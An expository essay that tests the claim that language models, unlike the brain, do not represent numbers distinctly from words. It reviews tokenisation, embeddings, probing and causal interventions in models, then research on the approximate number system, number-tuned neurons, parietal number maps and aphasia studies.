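# How language models represent numbers, compared with how the brain represents numbers and words

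## The claim in dispute and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. That writing contains numbers both as numerals ("7", "1234") and as number words ("seven"). The model has to turn both into vectors, which are long lists of values, before it can compute with them. For more than half a century, psychologists and neuroscientists have studied how people represent quantity. We can use their work to compare whether language models and the brain set numbers apart from other words.

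Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) wrote in the abstract of *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* that language models "do not differentially represent numbers", whereas neuroscience has identified "distinct neural representations for numbers and words".

Those sentences state the paper's premise, though they read like findings. The experiments used six models, including BERT and GPT-2, mostly in versions with 110 to 140 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Shah and colleagues gave each model the numbers 1 to 9 in three formats ("seven", "Seven" and "7") and measured how similar the model's vectors were for each pair of numbers. The pattern of similarities matched fairly well the time people need to say which of two numbers is larger. But the study compared numbers only with each other, never with a word like "chair", so it could not show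 whether a model treats numbers differently from other words. The researchers also rescaled the similarities to run from 0 to 1, which removes information about how closely the numbers cluster as a group.

Their claim is not entirely clear. They mention earlier researchers who altered a model's architecture so that it treated numbers as distinct from words, and they write that language models lack the neural circuitry that supports number in the human brain. The most natural reading is therefore that ordinary language models have no components designed specifically for numbers, which is close to true. What a model *learns* to do with numbers is a separate question, and answering it has to begin with how a number is converted into input for the model.

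### From "7" to a vector

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads. Most tokenisers are built by byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a collection of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common words tend to become single tokens, as "seven" did in every model that Shah and colleagues used.

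Tokenisers divide numerals less neatly. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, showed that in GPT-3's tokeniser a number such as 710 could have its own token while 711 had none, only because of how often each appeared in the text collection. Many developers have since overridden the procedure with a rule for digits. Some split every numeral into single digits. Others give each string of one, two or three digits its own token and split longer numerals into groups of three, starting from the left.

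| How the tokeniser treats digits | "7" | "711" | "1234" | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 7 | 7 · 1 · 1 | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral |
| Up to three digits, from the left | 7 | 711 | 123 · 4 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Byte pair encoding with no digit rule | 7 | depends on the text collection | depends on the text collection | GPT-3, Claude 2.1 |

Developers have not settled on one way to split numerals into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that the Qwen models take numerals one digit at a time, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every numeral of up to three digits.

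Cutting from the left splits "1234" into "123" and "4", but "1,234" into "1", the comma and "234". The consecutive numbers 999 and 1000 have no token in common, since 1000 is split into "100" and "0". Singh and Strouse found that the direction of the cut affects how well models add.

Next, the model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) calls the embedding matrix a "simple look-up table". One table covers the whole vocabulary, with separate rows for "7", "seven" and "chair". The rows start out meaningless, and training adjusts them. Nothing in the set-up specifies that the row for "7" stands for a quantity or is related to the row for "seven".

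The embedding is only the starting point. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step like this, leaving out some rescaling:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, and h(0) is the embedding. Attention carries information between positions in the text. The MLP, a small network inside each layer, processes each position separately. Both apply the same learned weights at every position, regardless of the token.

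A three-digit table has no row for 1234, so if the model represents that quantity at all, it has to assemble the representation from "123" and "4" in the hidden states. A model that processes text strictly left to right can do this only from the "4" onwards, because the hidden state at "123" is computed without the tokens that follow.

Context matters for short numerals too. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky et al., 2025) gives the example of 911, which can be a quantity or a string of digits, as in the American emergency number. The embedding is the same in both cases, and only the later hidden states can differ.

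### Reading and changing a model's vectors

The simplest measurement is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it ignores their length. Shah and colleagues used it and assumed that the more similar two vectors are, the longer a person would take to tell apart the two numbers they represent. They needed some assumption of this kind because a language model has no reaction times of its own.

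A probe is a small model trained to read some property from the hidden states of a larger model, which stays fixed. A linear probe only multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. Marjieh and colleagues, for instance, trained linear probes to read from one hidden state how far apart the two numbers in a question were, using 9,500 random pairs of numbers.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes several ways probes can mislead. A flexible probe may memorise its training examples. One check is to shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If it scores 90% on the true labels and 85% on the shuffled ones, its accuracy is very little evidence about the model. A more serious problem is that the model may not use the information the probe finds. In one experiment Belinkov describes, researchers trained models on data where a certain property was useless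 for the task, and probes could still recover that property.

A linear probe can also fail to read a pattern that is clear in the vectors. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text. The LSTM's number embeddings had the stronger pattern repeating every ten numbers, but a linear probe could not read a number's last digit from them better than chance. On the transformer's embeddings, a linear probe scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

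To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and observe the output. This is called a causal intervention. The most common kind, activation patching, takes three runs of the model, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains. Suppose the first run asks whether 7 is larger than 5 and the second asks whether 3 is larger than 5. The third run repeats the second question, but the researcher replaces one hidden state with the corresponding one from the first run. If the answer changes from no to yes, it depended on information in that hidden state.

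Another kind of intervention shifts the hidden states along a chosen direction. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) used a probe to find the direction that separates numbers below 10 from the rest, added it in varying amounts, and recorded how the model's confidence changed when it picked the larger of two numbers. Ten random directions of the same length served as the control, since disturbing the hidden states in any direction might change the model's confidence.

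Enough interventions of this kind can identify a circuit, a subset of the model's components and the connections between them that suffices for a given task. Barez and colleagues list numerical comparison among the tasks for which researchers have found a circuit. To test whether a model uses separate components for numbers, one could find a circuit for arithmetic and another for grammar and measure how much they overlap. But a small overlap might come from the method, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that different ways of setting up the patching can yield different circuits for the same model and task.

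### Comparing two sets of similarities

None of these tools compares a model with a brain. Nobody knows which unit of GPT-2 should correspond to which patch of cortex, and probably none does. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing the relations between items rather than individual units. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes it in three steps. Researchers first record the pattern of activity that each item evokes. They then calculate how similar each pair of patterns is and put the results in a matrix. Finally, they correlate that matrix with one from another source, which may be a second brain area, a model, people's judgements or a theory.

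A similarity matrix for the numbers 1, 2, 8 and 9 has four rows and four columns. It is symmetric, and its diagonal compares each number with itself, so the six pairs of different numbers hold all the information. Suppose a theory holds that similarity falls as the difference between the numbers' logarithms grows, on a scale where the least similar pair gets 0 and identical numbers get 1. Suppose also that a model's hidden states give the cosine similarities below, which are invented for the example.

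| Pair | Theory | Rank | Model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.68 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 2 and 8 | 0.37 | 3 | 0.78 | 3 |
| 2 and 9 | 0.32 | 4 | 0.74 | 5 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.00 | 6 | 0.70 | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two columns of ranks. Four pairs differ by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or about 0.89. The correlation is high even though the theory's similarities run from 0 to 0.95 and the model's are all at least 0.70, because it depends only on the order of the similarities.

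A high correlation also doesn't rule out rival theories. Cacioli compared hidden states for the numbers 4 to 20 with a logarithmic matrix of this sort, and in one version of Llama 3 the best layer reached a correlation of 0.921. A second matrix, with an extra jump between 9 and 10, reached 0.940. The first would have looked like an excellent fit if Cacioli had tried it alone. Comparing several candidates is more informative, but it can identify the right one only if somebody has thought of it. The conclusion also depends on the choice of items. A matrix of numbers alone can't test the 2023 claim, however well it fits, because the test needs rows for words such as "chair" and "river".

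### What evidence from the brain can establish

Brain research also distinguishes between tissue that takes part in a task and tissue the task needs, and *Human Temporal Cortical Single Neuron Activity during Language* (Ojemann, 2013) sorts the methods by this distinction. Functional imaging (fMRI) shows where activity changes during a task. Recording from single neurons shows which cells change their firing, in far finer detail, but it is possible only during medical treatment, usually for epilepsy, and only in areas the surgeon has a medical reason to reach. Neither method shows that the task would fail without that tissue, but brain damage can, as can electrical stimulation that disrupts a small area.

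The two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions. In the recordings that Ojemann reviews, naming objects changed the firing of 30% of the neurons sampled in the left hemisphere and 32% in the right, but damage to the temporal lobe disturbs language only when it is on the dominant side, usually the left.

The strongest pattern is a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs ability A and spares B, while damage to another area impairs B and spares A (*Methods matter*). *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* (Genon, Reid and colleagues, 2018) points out limits even here: patients may have had deficits before the injury, brains reorganise afterwards, and different neural systems can produce the same behaviour. Still, a probe is roughly comparable to an fMRI scan, and an intervention to a lesion study, so it would be unfair to judge brains by one kind of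 evidence and models by the other.

### Three meanings of "distinct"

A system could represent numbers distinctly by having **a dedicated input format** for them. Dutulescu and colleagues put a special marker in front of every number and computed the marker's embedding from the number's value, so that the model receives the magnitude of 14 along with the tokens for "14". Ordinary models have no such format, so under this meaning the claim about models is very nearly right. The exception is any tokeniser rule that splits digits into ones or threes and leaves letters alone, which is a minor form of special treatment for numerals.

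Numbers could instead occupy **a separate region or direction in the vectors**. In this sense, the claim conflicts with *Aligned at the Start* (2024), which found symbols and numbers "distinctly separated from other tokens in the embedding space", with further groupings for years, percentages and sums of money. But this standard is easy to meet. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) sorted the output embeddings of a model called OLMoE into 50 clusters, one of which held three-digit numbers. When it sorted the same embeddings into 5,000 clusters, one was for bees. If numbers are distinct only in the way that bees are, the contrast with the brain is much less interesting.

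Number words such as "seven" are also hard to classify, since they could count as either numbers or words. In the small model ALBERT, *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) found numerals and number words in two separate clusters, with values rising in the same direction in both. A model can have either a distinct region for numbers or a direction that tracks their value without having the other.

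The most demanding meaning is **separate machinery**, meaning components that the model needs for numbers but not for the rest of language. Since a transformer applies the same weights at every position, no such division exists when training starts. It would have to develop during training, with certain attention heads or MLP units coming to matter for quantities and little else. Probes and similarity matrices cannot settle whether this happens, so testing it requires interventions. Ideally, these would show a double dissociation, where disabling one set of components ruins arithmetic but spares grammar, and disabling another set does the reverse.

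The word "region" makes it easier to switch between meanings of "distinct" in the middle of a comparison. A brain region is a place, whereas a region in a model's vectors is a range of values that the same set of units can take. The nearest counterpart in the brain to a model's region is therefore a pattern of activity within a single area. A patient who can no longer calculate but still speaks fluently is evidence about the brain's machinery, so comparing that patient with a model's embedding table would apply one meaning of "distinct" to the brain and another to the model.

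## How the brain represents quantity

According to *Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers*, Moyer and Landauer showed in 1967 that people compare two numerals faster, and with fewer errors, when the numbers are further apart. Psychologists call this the distance effect. For example, adults take longer to judge that 9 is larger than 8 than that 9 is larger than 1, though they are equally sure of both. There is also a size effect, in which small numbers are easier to compare than large ones the same distance apart, so 1 and 2 take less time than 8 and 9.

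The differences in response time are small but reliable. *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects* (Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova, 2016) analysed how 18 students picked the larger of two digits, using every pair from 1 to 9. Response time fell by about 20 milliseconds for each extra unit of distance between the digits and rose by about 7 milliseconds for each unit added to their sum. At these rates, comparing 8 with 9 takes roughly 100 milliseconds longer than comparing 1 with 2, although both pairs differ by one.

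### A line that predicts the effects

The usual explanation reduces both effects to a third, the ratio effect, in which a comparison is easier when one number is many times larger than the other. A logarithmic number line would account for this. If the mind places each number n at ln n, the gap between a and b is ln b − ln a = ln(b/a), which depends only on their ratio.

| Pair | Difference | Ratio | Gap on the logarithmic line | Predicted time (in units of K) |
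|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 8 | 9 | 2.20 | 0.12 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 and 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 8 and 9 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.12 | 2.20 |

On a logarithmic scale, the widest gap between any two digits from 1 to 9 is between 1 and 9, which gives the distance effect. The gap between 1 and 2 is almost six times the gap between 8 and 9, which gives the size effect. 4 and 8 are as far apart as 1 and 2 because both pairs have the same ratio.

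The last column uses the formula that Moyer and Landauer proposed for response times, K × ln(large/(large − small)), where K is a constant. It ranks the pairs in the opposite order to the gaps, as it should, since a wide gap makes for a quick answer. (That 0.12 and 2.20 simply change places between the two columns is an accident of these particular numbers.)

The theory adds noise to the number line to explain why people can be slow or wrong when comparing 8 and 9, even though the two numbers occupy different points on it. Each time a person sees an 8, the internal signal lands somewhere near the right point, and the more the signals for two numbers overlap, the harder it is to tell which is larger. In one version of the theory, the line is logarithmic and the scatter can have the same width everywhere. A rival version spaces the numbers evenly and lets the scatter grow in proportion to the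 number. Both versions follow Weber's law, the rule that how well people tell two stimuli apart depends on their ratio, and response times provide little evidence for one over the other. Psychologists call the proposed system the approximate number system, and many of them think that humans share it with other animals.

### Neurons that prefer a number

Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, looked for the scale in single neurons. They recorded from the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in rhesus monkeys that had to judge and remember how many items a display contained. Some neurons there are tuned to number, which means that each fires most for one number of items, its preferred number, and less the further the displayed number is from it.

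Neurons that prefer larger numbers have wider tuning curves. Suppose a neuron's response falls to half its peak when the number shown differs from its preferred number by a factor of 1.5. A neuron that prefers 2 then reaches half its peak at about 1.3 and at 3, while one that prefers 20 does so at about 13 and at 30. On a linear axis, the second curve is ten times as wide as the first, and both stretch further upwards than downwards. On a logarithmic axis, the two curves are symmetrical and have the same width. Nieder and Miller found that a compressed scale of this general kind best described both the monkeys' choices and their neurons' responses. The compression was present while the monkeys viewed the display and did not increase while they remembered it.

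Neurons like these could produce the behavioural effects, because displays of 8 and 9 items excite largely the same neurons to similar degrees, while displays of 1 and 2 excite groups that overlap much less. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes the same kind of tuning in humans, monkeys and birds.

Neurons can also represent quantity without being tuned to a preferred number. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found monkey neurons whose firing changed steadily as the number of items went from 2 to 32. They suggested that tuned neurons might derive their preferences from the input of these cells.

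All these animals judged sets of objects, but a language model reads numerals, so recordings from people, who can do both, are more relevant. Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018), in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, recorded 585 neurons in nine neurosurgical patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, the inner part of the temporal lobe that includes the hippocampus. The patients added or subtracted numbers from 1 to 5, shown as dots in half of the trials and as numerals in the rest. The main analysis covered only the first number and the pause after it, before the patients knew whether to add or subtract.

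| | Dots | Numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons tuned to number (chance: 1%) | 16% | 3% |
| Share in the parahippocampal cortex, the highest of the four areas | 29% | 6% |
| Accuracy of a classifier reading the number from the tuned neurons (chance: 20%) | 66% | 39% |
| Gradual decline away from the preferred number | clear | slight |

Only six neurons, or 1%, responded selectively to number both as dots and as numerals, compared with about three expected by chance. Four of the six preferred the same number in both formats, but the sample is too small to establish a pattern. Kutter and colleagues concluded that largely separate populations of neurons encode the two formats.

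The neurons for numerals were also more categorical than those for dots. When the classifier misread a number of dots, it usually chose a neighbouring number, but its errors with numerals hardly depended on distance. The University of Tübingen's announcement, *nerve cells in the human brain can count*, instead emphasised that a neuron for the digit 3 also responds somewhat to 2 and 4, and concluded that digits must be closely tied to an idea of quantity. The recordings do show responses falling slightly as digits get further from the preferred one, but this evidence comes from 16 neurons.

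The numbers tested also ranged only from 1 to 5, and people can take in up to about four objects at a glance. In later recordings by the same group, patients judged whether a number of dots was even or odd. They usually answered correctly and without hesitation when there were fewer than five dots, but from five upward their response times and errors rose steadily (University of Bonn, 2023). The group concluded that medial temporal neurons represent small and large numbers in distinct ways, so findings about small numbers may not apply to larger ones.

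Theories usually place the sense of quantity in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe towards the top and back of the head, rather than in the medial temporal lobe. Recordings from the human parietal lobe are rarer than those from the medial temporal lobe. Simon Jacob and colleagues, whose work Paul Hellmich summarised for the Technical University of Munich, placed electrode arrays in patients during awake brain surgery and found parietal neurons tuned to non-symbolic and symbolic numbers.

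### Maps of number in the parietal lobe

Functional imaging cannot resolve single neurons, but it has shown that neurons preferring similar numbers of dots lie close together. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* describes six areas, three of them in the parietal lobe, in which the preferred number changes gradually along the surface of the cortex. The same network appeared whether people viewed 1 to 7 dots or 1 to 64.

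Such maps had been much harder to find for numerals. In *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain* (October 2026), Valério, Debray and colleagues reported one in the parietal lobe. The senior author is Stanislas Dehaene, who has argued for the mental number line since the early 1990s. The team knew of only one earlier fMRI study that had found tuning to numerals. That tuning was lower in the brain, where the temporal and occipital lobes meet.

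Valério and colleagues scanned twenty adults with a scientific secondary education in a 7-tesla scanner, whose strong magnet made it possible to measure activity in voxels, cubes of tissue 1.2 millimetres on a side. A new number appeared every four seconds on average, and the participants pressed a button to say whether it was larger or smaller than the one before. The study used twelve numbers: the integers from 0 to 5 and the fractions 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/2 and 5/2. Because the fractions contained the same digits as the integers, the researchers could test whether the brain was responding to the digits or the magnitude. The activity for 1/4 should resemble the activity for 4 if the brain was responding to the digits, but be closer to the activity for 0 if it was responding to the magnitude.

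People found fractions harder, taking 1,192 milliseconds on average to compare two fractions and 808 to compare two integers. But the distance effect appeared in every combination, including when a fraction followed an integer. The logarithm of the distance predicted performance better than the distance itself.

The researchers then analysed the activity patterns for the twelve numbers in three ways. The first, principal component analysis, finds the directions along which a set of patterns varies most. The strongest component separated fractions from integers. The second ordered all twelve numbers almost perfectly by magnitude, with fractions and integers mixed together. The two components accounted for 36% of the variance. When participants were analysed individually, the first component appeared in 14 of the 20 and the second in 13. The brain's response to a number therefore depended on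 its magnitude, but depended more on whether it was a fraction or an integer.

In the second analysis, Valério and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to test whether the numerical distance between a fraction and an integer predicted how much their patterns of brain activity differed, after controlling for category and for distances among integers and among fractions. Distance predicted this difference in the intraparietal sulcus, in other math-responsive areas in the temporal and frontal lobes, and in the hippocampus. For example, the pattern for 1/4 was more similar to the pattern for 0 than to the pattern for 4.

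These two results could hold even if the neurons for different numbers were scattered at random. To look for a map, the researchers fitted a bell-shaped tuning curve to each voxel, once with the integers and once with the fractions, and tested whether voxels that preferred small integers also preferred small fractions. The correlation between the two preferences was only 0.09 across all the areas that respond to mathematics, but 0.69 in the front part of the intraparietal sulcus and the adjoining cortex. Voxels that preferred small numbers lay at the front of this region and those that preferred larger numbers lay further back, for both integers and fractions. In separate analyses of each participant, 14 people showed this general pattern for integers and 15 for fractions.

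So the cortex does seem to have a short number line laid out on it. Very few voxels preferred 4 or 5, and the largest fraction was 2.5. The study used only twelve small numbers, so it could not show how the brain represents numbers like 42 or 1234, which people may have to build up from their digits.

### What the comparison task contributes

Participants compared magnitudes throughout this experiment. Valério and colleagues think that the task amplified a representation that educated adults already have, but they also consider it tenable that people have several representations by default and build a shared one when a task requires it. They expect that if integers and fractions were shown in separate runs, each might have its own small-to-large gradient, and the two might no longer align. The scale might also shift with the range of numbers, so that if the numbers ran from 5 to 10, the region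 that responded to 0 might respond to 5.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory gives some reason for caution. In *Exploring the Neural Representation of Elementary Math Concepts*, Debray, Valerio and colleagues (2025) also used a 7-tesla scanner, but asked 18 people to judge how similar two concepts were, presented as written words such as "three", "third" and "triangle". People rated items that share a number as more alike. Their brain activity differed between integers, fractions and shapes, but the researchers detected no match in magnitude across these categories in any of the six areas they examined. Besides having a different task, this experiment used number words where the later one used numerals, and it included only three fractions.

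Debray and colleagues also measured the distances between their items' GloVe vectors, which are word embeddings computed from how often words occur near each other in text. These distances predicted people's similarity ratings well, but only weakly predicted brain activity in temporal and frontal areas. Patterns of word use thus accounted for part of the brain's response to number concepts that the researchers' own matrices of magnitude had not.

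Researchers also disagree about whether fractions and integers share one abstract code for magnitude. Imaging data from DeWolf and colleagues (2015) suggested that they have different codes. Valério and colleagues reply that DeWolf's team showed each type of number in a separate run, so participants could use a special strategy for fractions, such as looking at the gap between the numerator and the denominator. They add that the earlier analysis did not compare the fine patterns of activity across types. Their explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the common scale depends on what people are trying to do. *Rational numbers*, a review of imaging studies, likewise finds that the intraparietal sulcus helps process fractions, decimals and whole numbers, with different patterns of activity for each.

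### Whether numerals and dots share a code

The 2026 experiment didn't include dots, so it doesn't answer the older question of whether the brain uses the same code to read "7" as it does to estimate seven objects. A shared code would mean that numerals connect directly to a sense of quantity that doesn't depend on language. Otherwise, the brain might handle numerals more like words.

Several results favour a shared code. In an experiment by Jacob and Nieder that Valério and colleagues describe, people saw one fraction repeatedly until activity in the front of the intraparietal sulcus declined. When a new fraction appeared, the activity recovered by an amount that depended on how far the new value was from the old one, even if the new fraction was written in words, such as "one-half". This shows a common response to two kinds of symbol. In *Distinct neural representations of perceptual and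 numerical absence in the human brain*, Barnett and Fleming (2026) compared a symbol with a set, using magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They found that the numeral zero and an empty set of dots evoke a shared representation, which differs from the representation of other absences, such as failing to see an object.

However, the single neurons that Kutter's group found to signal zero each responded either to the numeral or to the empty set, never to both, as Kutter explains in Neuroscience News' *Brain Identifies Zero as a Number, Not “Nothing”*. The group had shown patients the numerals 0 to 9 and the corresponding sets of dots.

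The two findings can both be right. A magnetic sensor or a voxel combines the activity of many neurons. If one population handles numerals and another handles dots, and the two lie side by side in a similar arrangement, the combined signal could look shared even if no single cell responds to both. The studies also measured different parts of the brain, since the patients' electrodes were in the temporal lobe. In the parietal lobe, *Mapping numerical perception and operations in relation to functional and anatomical landmarks* (2020) found that the upper and inner parts of the intraparietal sulcus responded more to seeing sets of objects than to single numerals, while the lower and outer parts were active mainly when people calculated or compared quantities. A response to both numerals and dots in the intraparietal sulcus is therefore weak evidence that they share one code.

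Krajcsi and colleagues review behavioural studies in which children's skill at comparing dots does not predict their skill at comparing numerals. Young children with dyscalculia, a specific difficulty in learning arithmetic, do worse than other children with numerals but not with dots, and the difficulty with dots appears only from the age of nine or ten. If numerals got their meaning from the system for dots, the difficulty with dots should appear first. Krajcsi and colleagues also cite imaging studies. Earlier ones found brain areas common to both notations, but studies with more sensitive methods found only activity specific to one notation.

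### The frequency explanation of the size effect

The most familiar argument for a shared code is still that the distance and size effects occur with numerals as well as dots. Krajcsi and colleagues dispute that argument too. They accept that the approximate number system handles dots, but propose that people store numerals in a network of nodes, much like the mental dictionary for words. In this account, the distance and size effects have separate causes.

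The size effect arises because small numbers occur far more often than large ones in everyday life, and people process familiar symbols faster. The distance effect may come from association. When someone compares all the digits from 1 to 9 equally often, 9 is the larger number every time, 8 is the larger in 87.5% of its comparisons and 7 in 75%. The digits 8 and 9 are therefore linked almost equally strongly to the answer "larger", which makes it hard to choose between them, while 1 is linked to "smaller" and 9 to "larger". Links between concepts such as "small" and "left" could also explain why people in Western cultures associate small numbers with the left and large ones with the right, which supporters of the number line take as a sign that the line is spatial.

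Ordinary response times do not show which account is right. In the experiment with 18 students, Moyer and Landauer's formula explained 88% of the variation between pairs, and the best version of the network account explained 89%. Errors are harder to explain with the number line. To match the students' overall error rate of 2.5%, the noise on the line has to be about 11% of each number. With that much noise, the standard formula predicts a wrong answer in more than a fifth of comparisons between 8 and 9, but Krajcsi and colleagues point out that people distinguish such pairs fairly precisely. A defender of the number line could reply that people also have an exact way to handle numerals, but that would mean the noisy line alone does not explain how people compare them.

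A more direct test is to change the frequencies. Krajcsi and colleagues taught students unfamiliar characters for the numbers 1 to 9, then had them compare the characters. One group (14 people in the analysis) saw all the characters equally often. The other (13 people) saw those for small numbers more often, as in everyday life. If the size effect comes from ratios, both groups should show it. Both groups showed a distance effect, but only the second showed a size effect. Its responses took about 39 milliseconds longer for each unit added to the sum of the two numbers.

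The study's weakness is that the students may not have learned to treat the characters as quantities. They might have memorized them as a list in a fixed order, like the letters of the alphabet, in which case the approximate number system would have had no quantities to process. To check, the researchers tested whether seeing a new character sped up the response to a digit of similar value. In the group that saw all characters equally often, the result was in the expected direction but fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065).

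Later experiments weaken this objection. Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026) report in *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect* that changing how often ordinary numerals appear also alters their size effect, although people already know what those numerals mean. They tested dots in the same way with 61 students. When large sets appeared more often than small ones, the size effect in response times weakened but did not reverse, and errors did not change significantly. The influence of frequency also faded during the session, whereas it stays stable with numerals.

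Leaving numbers out of a comparison task can test whether the distance effect comes from the numbers' values or from associations based on how often each number is the larger. If people compare only 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, then 3 and 7 are four apart in value but next to each other when ranked by how often they are the larger. In earlier experiments of this type, responses to numerals and invented symbols followed the associations. Krajcsi and Kojouharova found the opposite with dots. In 28 students, a model based on values explained 62% of the variation in response times, against 44% for the model based on associations. The theory of a noisy number line therefore fits responses to dots, but apparently not responses to numerals. Most of this work comes from one research group and uses small samples of students, but unlike experiments with ordinary comparisons, it tests the theories where their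 predictions differ.

If the frequency explanation is right, a system that learned its numbers from text could show distance and size effects without having anything like a sense of quantity, because small numbers are common in text too. Numbers would also be more like words in the human brain, since numerals would have a store organised like vocabulary. This wouldn't show whether calculation uses the brain's language areas, because two stores can follow similar principles in different parts of the brain.

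It even suggests another explanation for the parietal map. Valério and colleagues presented every transition between their twelve numbers equally often, so 0 was always the smaller number, 5 was always the larger, and 1 was the larger in five of its eleven comparisons. A brain area that tracked how often each number had been the larger would put the integers and fractions in the same order as one that tracked their magnitude. Switching the response buttons between runs rules out a link to a particular finger, but not a link to the answer "larger". Repeating the experiment with a gap in the range, for example with 0, 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9, could distinguish the two explanations. If the map follows magnitude, the patterns for 2 and 7 should differ much more than those for 1 and 2.

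## How far the brain separates numbers from words

Much of the research on this question tests the triple-code model, which Stanislas Dehaene proposed in 1992. In this model, the brain represents numbers in three formats, or codes, each in its own part of the cortex, and can convert one code into another. *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy*, a review of patients with damage to the parietal lobe, lists the tasks that each code supports.

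| Code | Location | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Visual (numerals) | Underside of the brain where the occipital and temporal lobes meet, in both hemispheres | Reading and writing numerals, calculating with several digits, judging odd or even |
| Verbal (number words) | Around the left Sylvian fissure, the deep groove above the temporal lobe, where the main language areas lie | Counting, recalling memorised facts such as times tables |
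| Quantity (rough position on a number line) | Intraparietal sulcus, in both hemispheres | Comparing, estimating, taking in small sets at a glance |

A person who reads "7 × 8" can give the answer without any sense of how large 56 is. The visual code first identifies the digits. *Arithmetic Memory Is Modality Specific* describes a direct connection from the visual code to the verbal code, which turns the digits into the words "seven times eight" without involving the quantity code. Those words prompt a memorised phrase that ends in "fifty-six", as the first half of a proverb prompts the second. If the person has to write the answer, the visual code supplies the digits 5 and 6.

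In the model, the question "is 62 more than 55?" is handled differently, because people don't memorise the answers to such questions. The visual code identifies both numerals and passes them to the quantity code, which gives each a rough position on the number line. Language is involved only if the person hears the question or says the answer aloud. The ratio of 62 to 55 (1.127) is almost the same as that of 9 to 8 (1.125), so a noisy logarithmic number line predicts that the two comparisons will be about equally hard. Experiments by Krajcsi's group suggest that people do not compare numerals this way, which is evidence against this part of the model.

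Few people know the answer to 83 − 47 by heart. For subtractions like this, *Examining the Triple Code Model in numerical cognition* describes an indirect route that uses both the language areas and the lower parietal lobe.

If the model is right, the brain has no single boundary between numbers and words. It would process the word "seven" as language but not the numeral "7", and it would store multiplication facts such as "seven eights are fifty-six" as phrases. Damage to the language areas should therefore disrupt number words and times tables but leave estimation and comparison intact.

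### Calculating without grammar

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with large lesions around the left Sylvian fissure and severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The men could still match most single words to pictures, but they could not use grammar to work out who did what to whom. For example, hearing "The man killed the lion" did not help them choose between a picture of a man killing a lion and one of a lion killing a man.

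Some arithmetic also depends on order and grouping. The answer to 59 − 13 differs from the answer to 13 − 59, and 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but ignoring the brackets and working from left to right gives 24. Varley and colleagues gave the men problems of both kinds, written in numerals.

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences with reversible roles (out of 100; chance: 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
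| Written sentences with reversible roles (out of 100; chance: 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtractions in both orders (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions in both orders (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Expressions with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |
| Ordinary additions (out of 20) | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Ordinary multiplications (out of 20) | 19 | 13 | 17 |

The men's scores on problems with brackets look weaker than their other scores, but only 7 of the 52 errors came from ignoring the brackets and working left to right. The men could also apply a rule repeatedly. When S.O. had to keep writing larger numbers without reaching 3, his answers included 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997, 2.999 and 2.9999.

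Both men also had trouble with number words. S.O. could write the correct numeral for every set of up to 20 counters, but the correct number word for only 14% of them. S.A. matched spoken number words between 20 and 100 to the right numerals less than half the time. Yet both could do sums with two- and three-digit numbers. If people had to translate numerals into words to calculate, the men's trouble with number words should have led to wrong answers.

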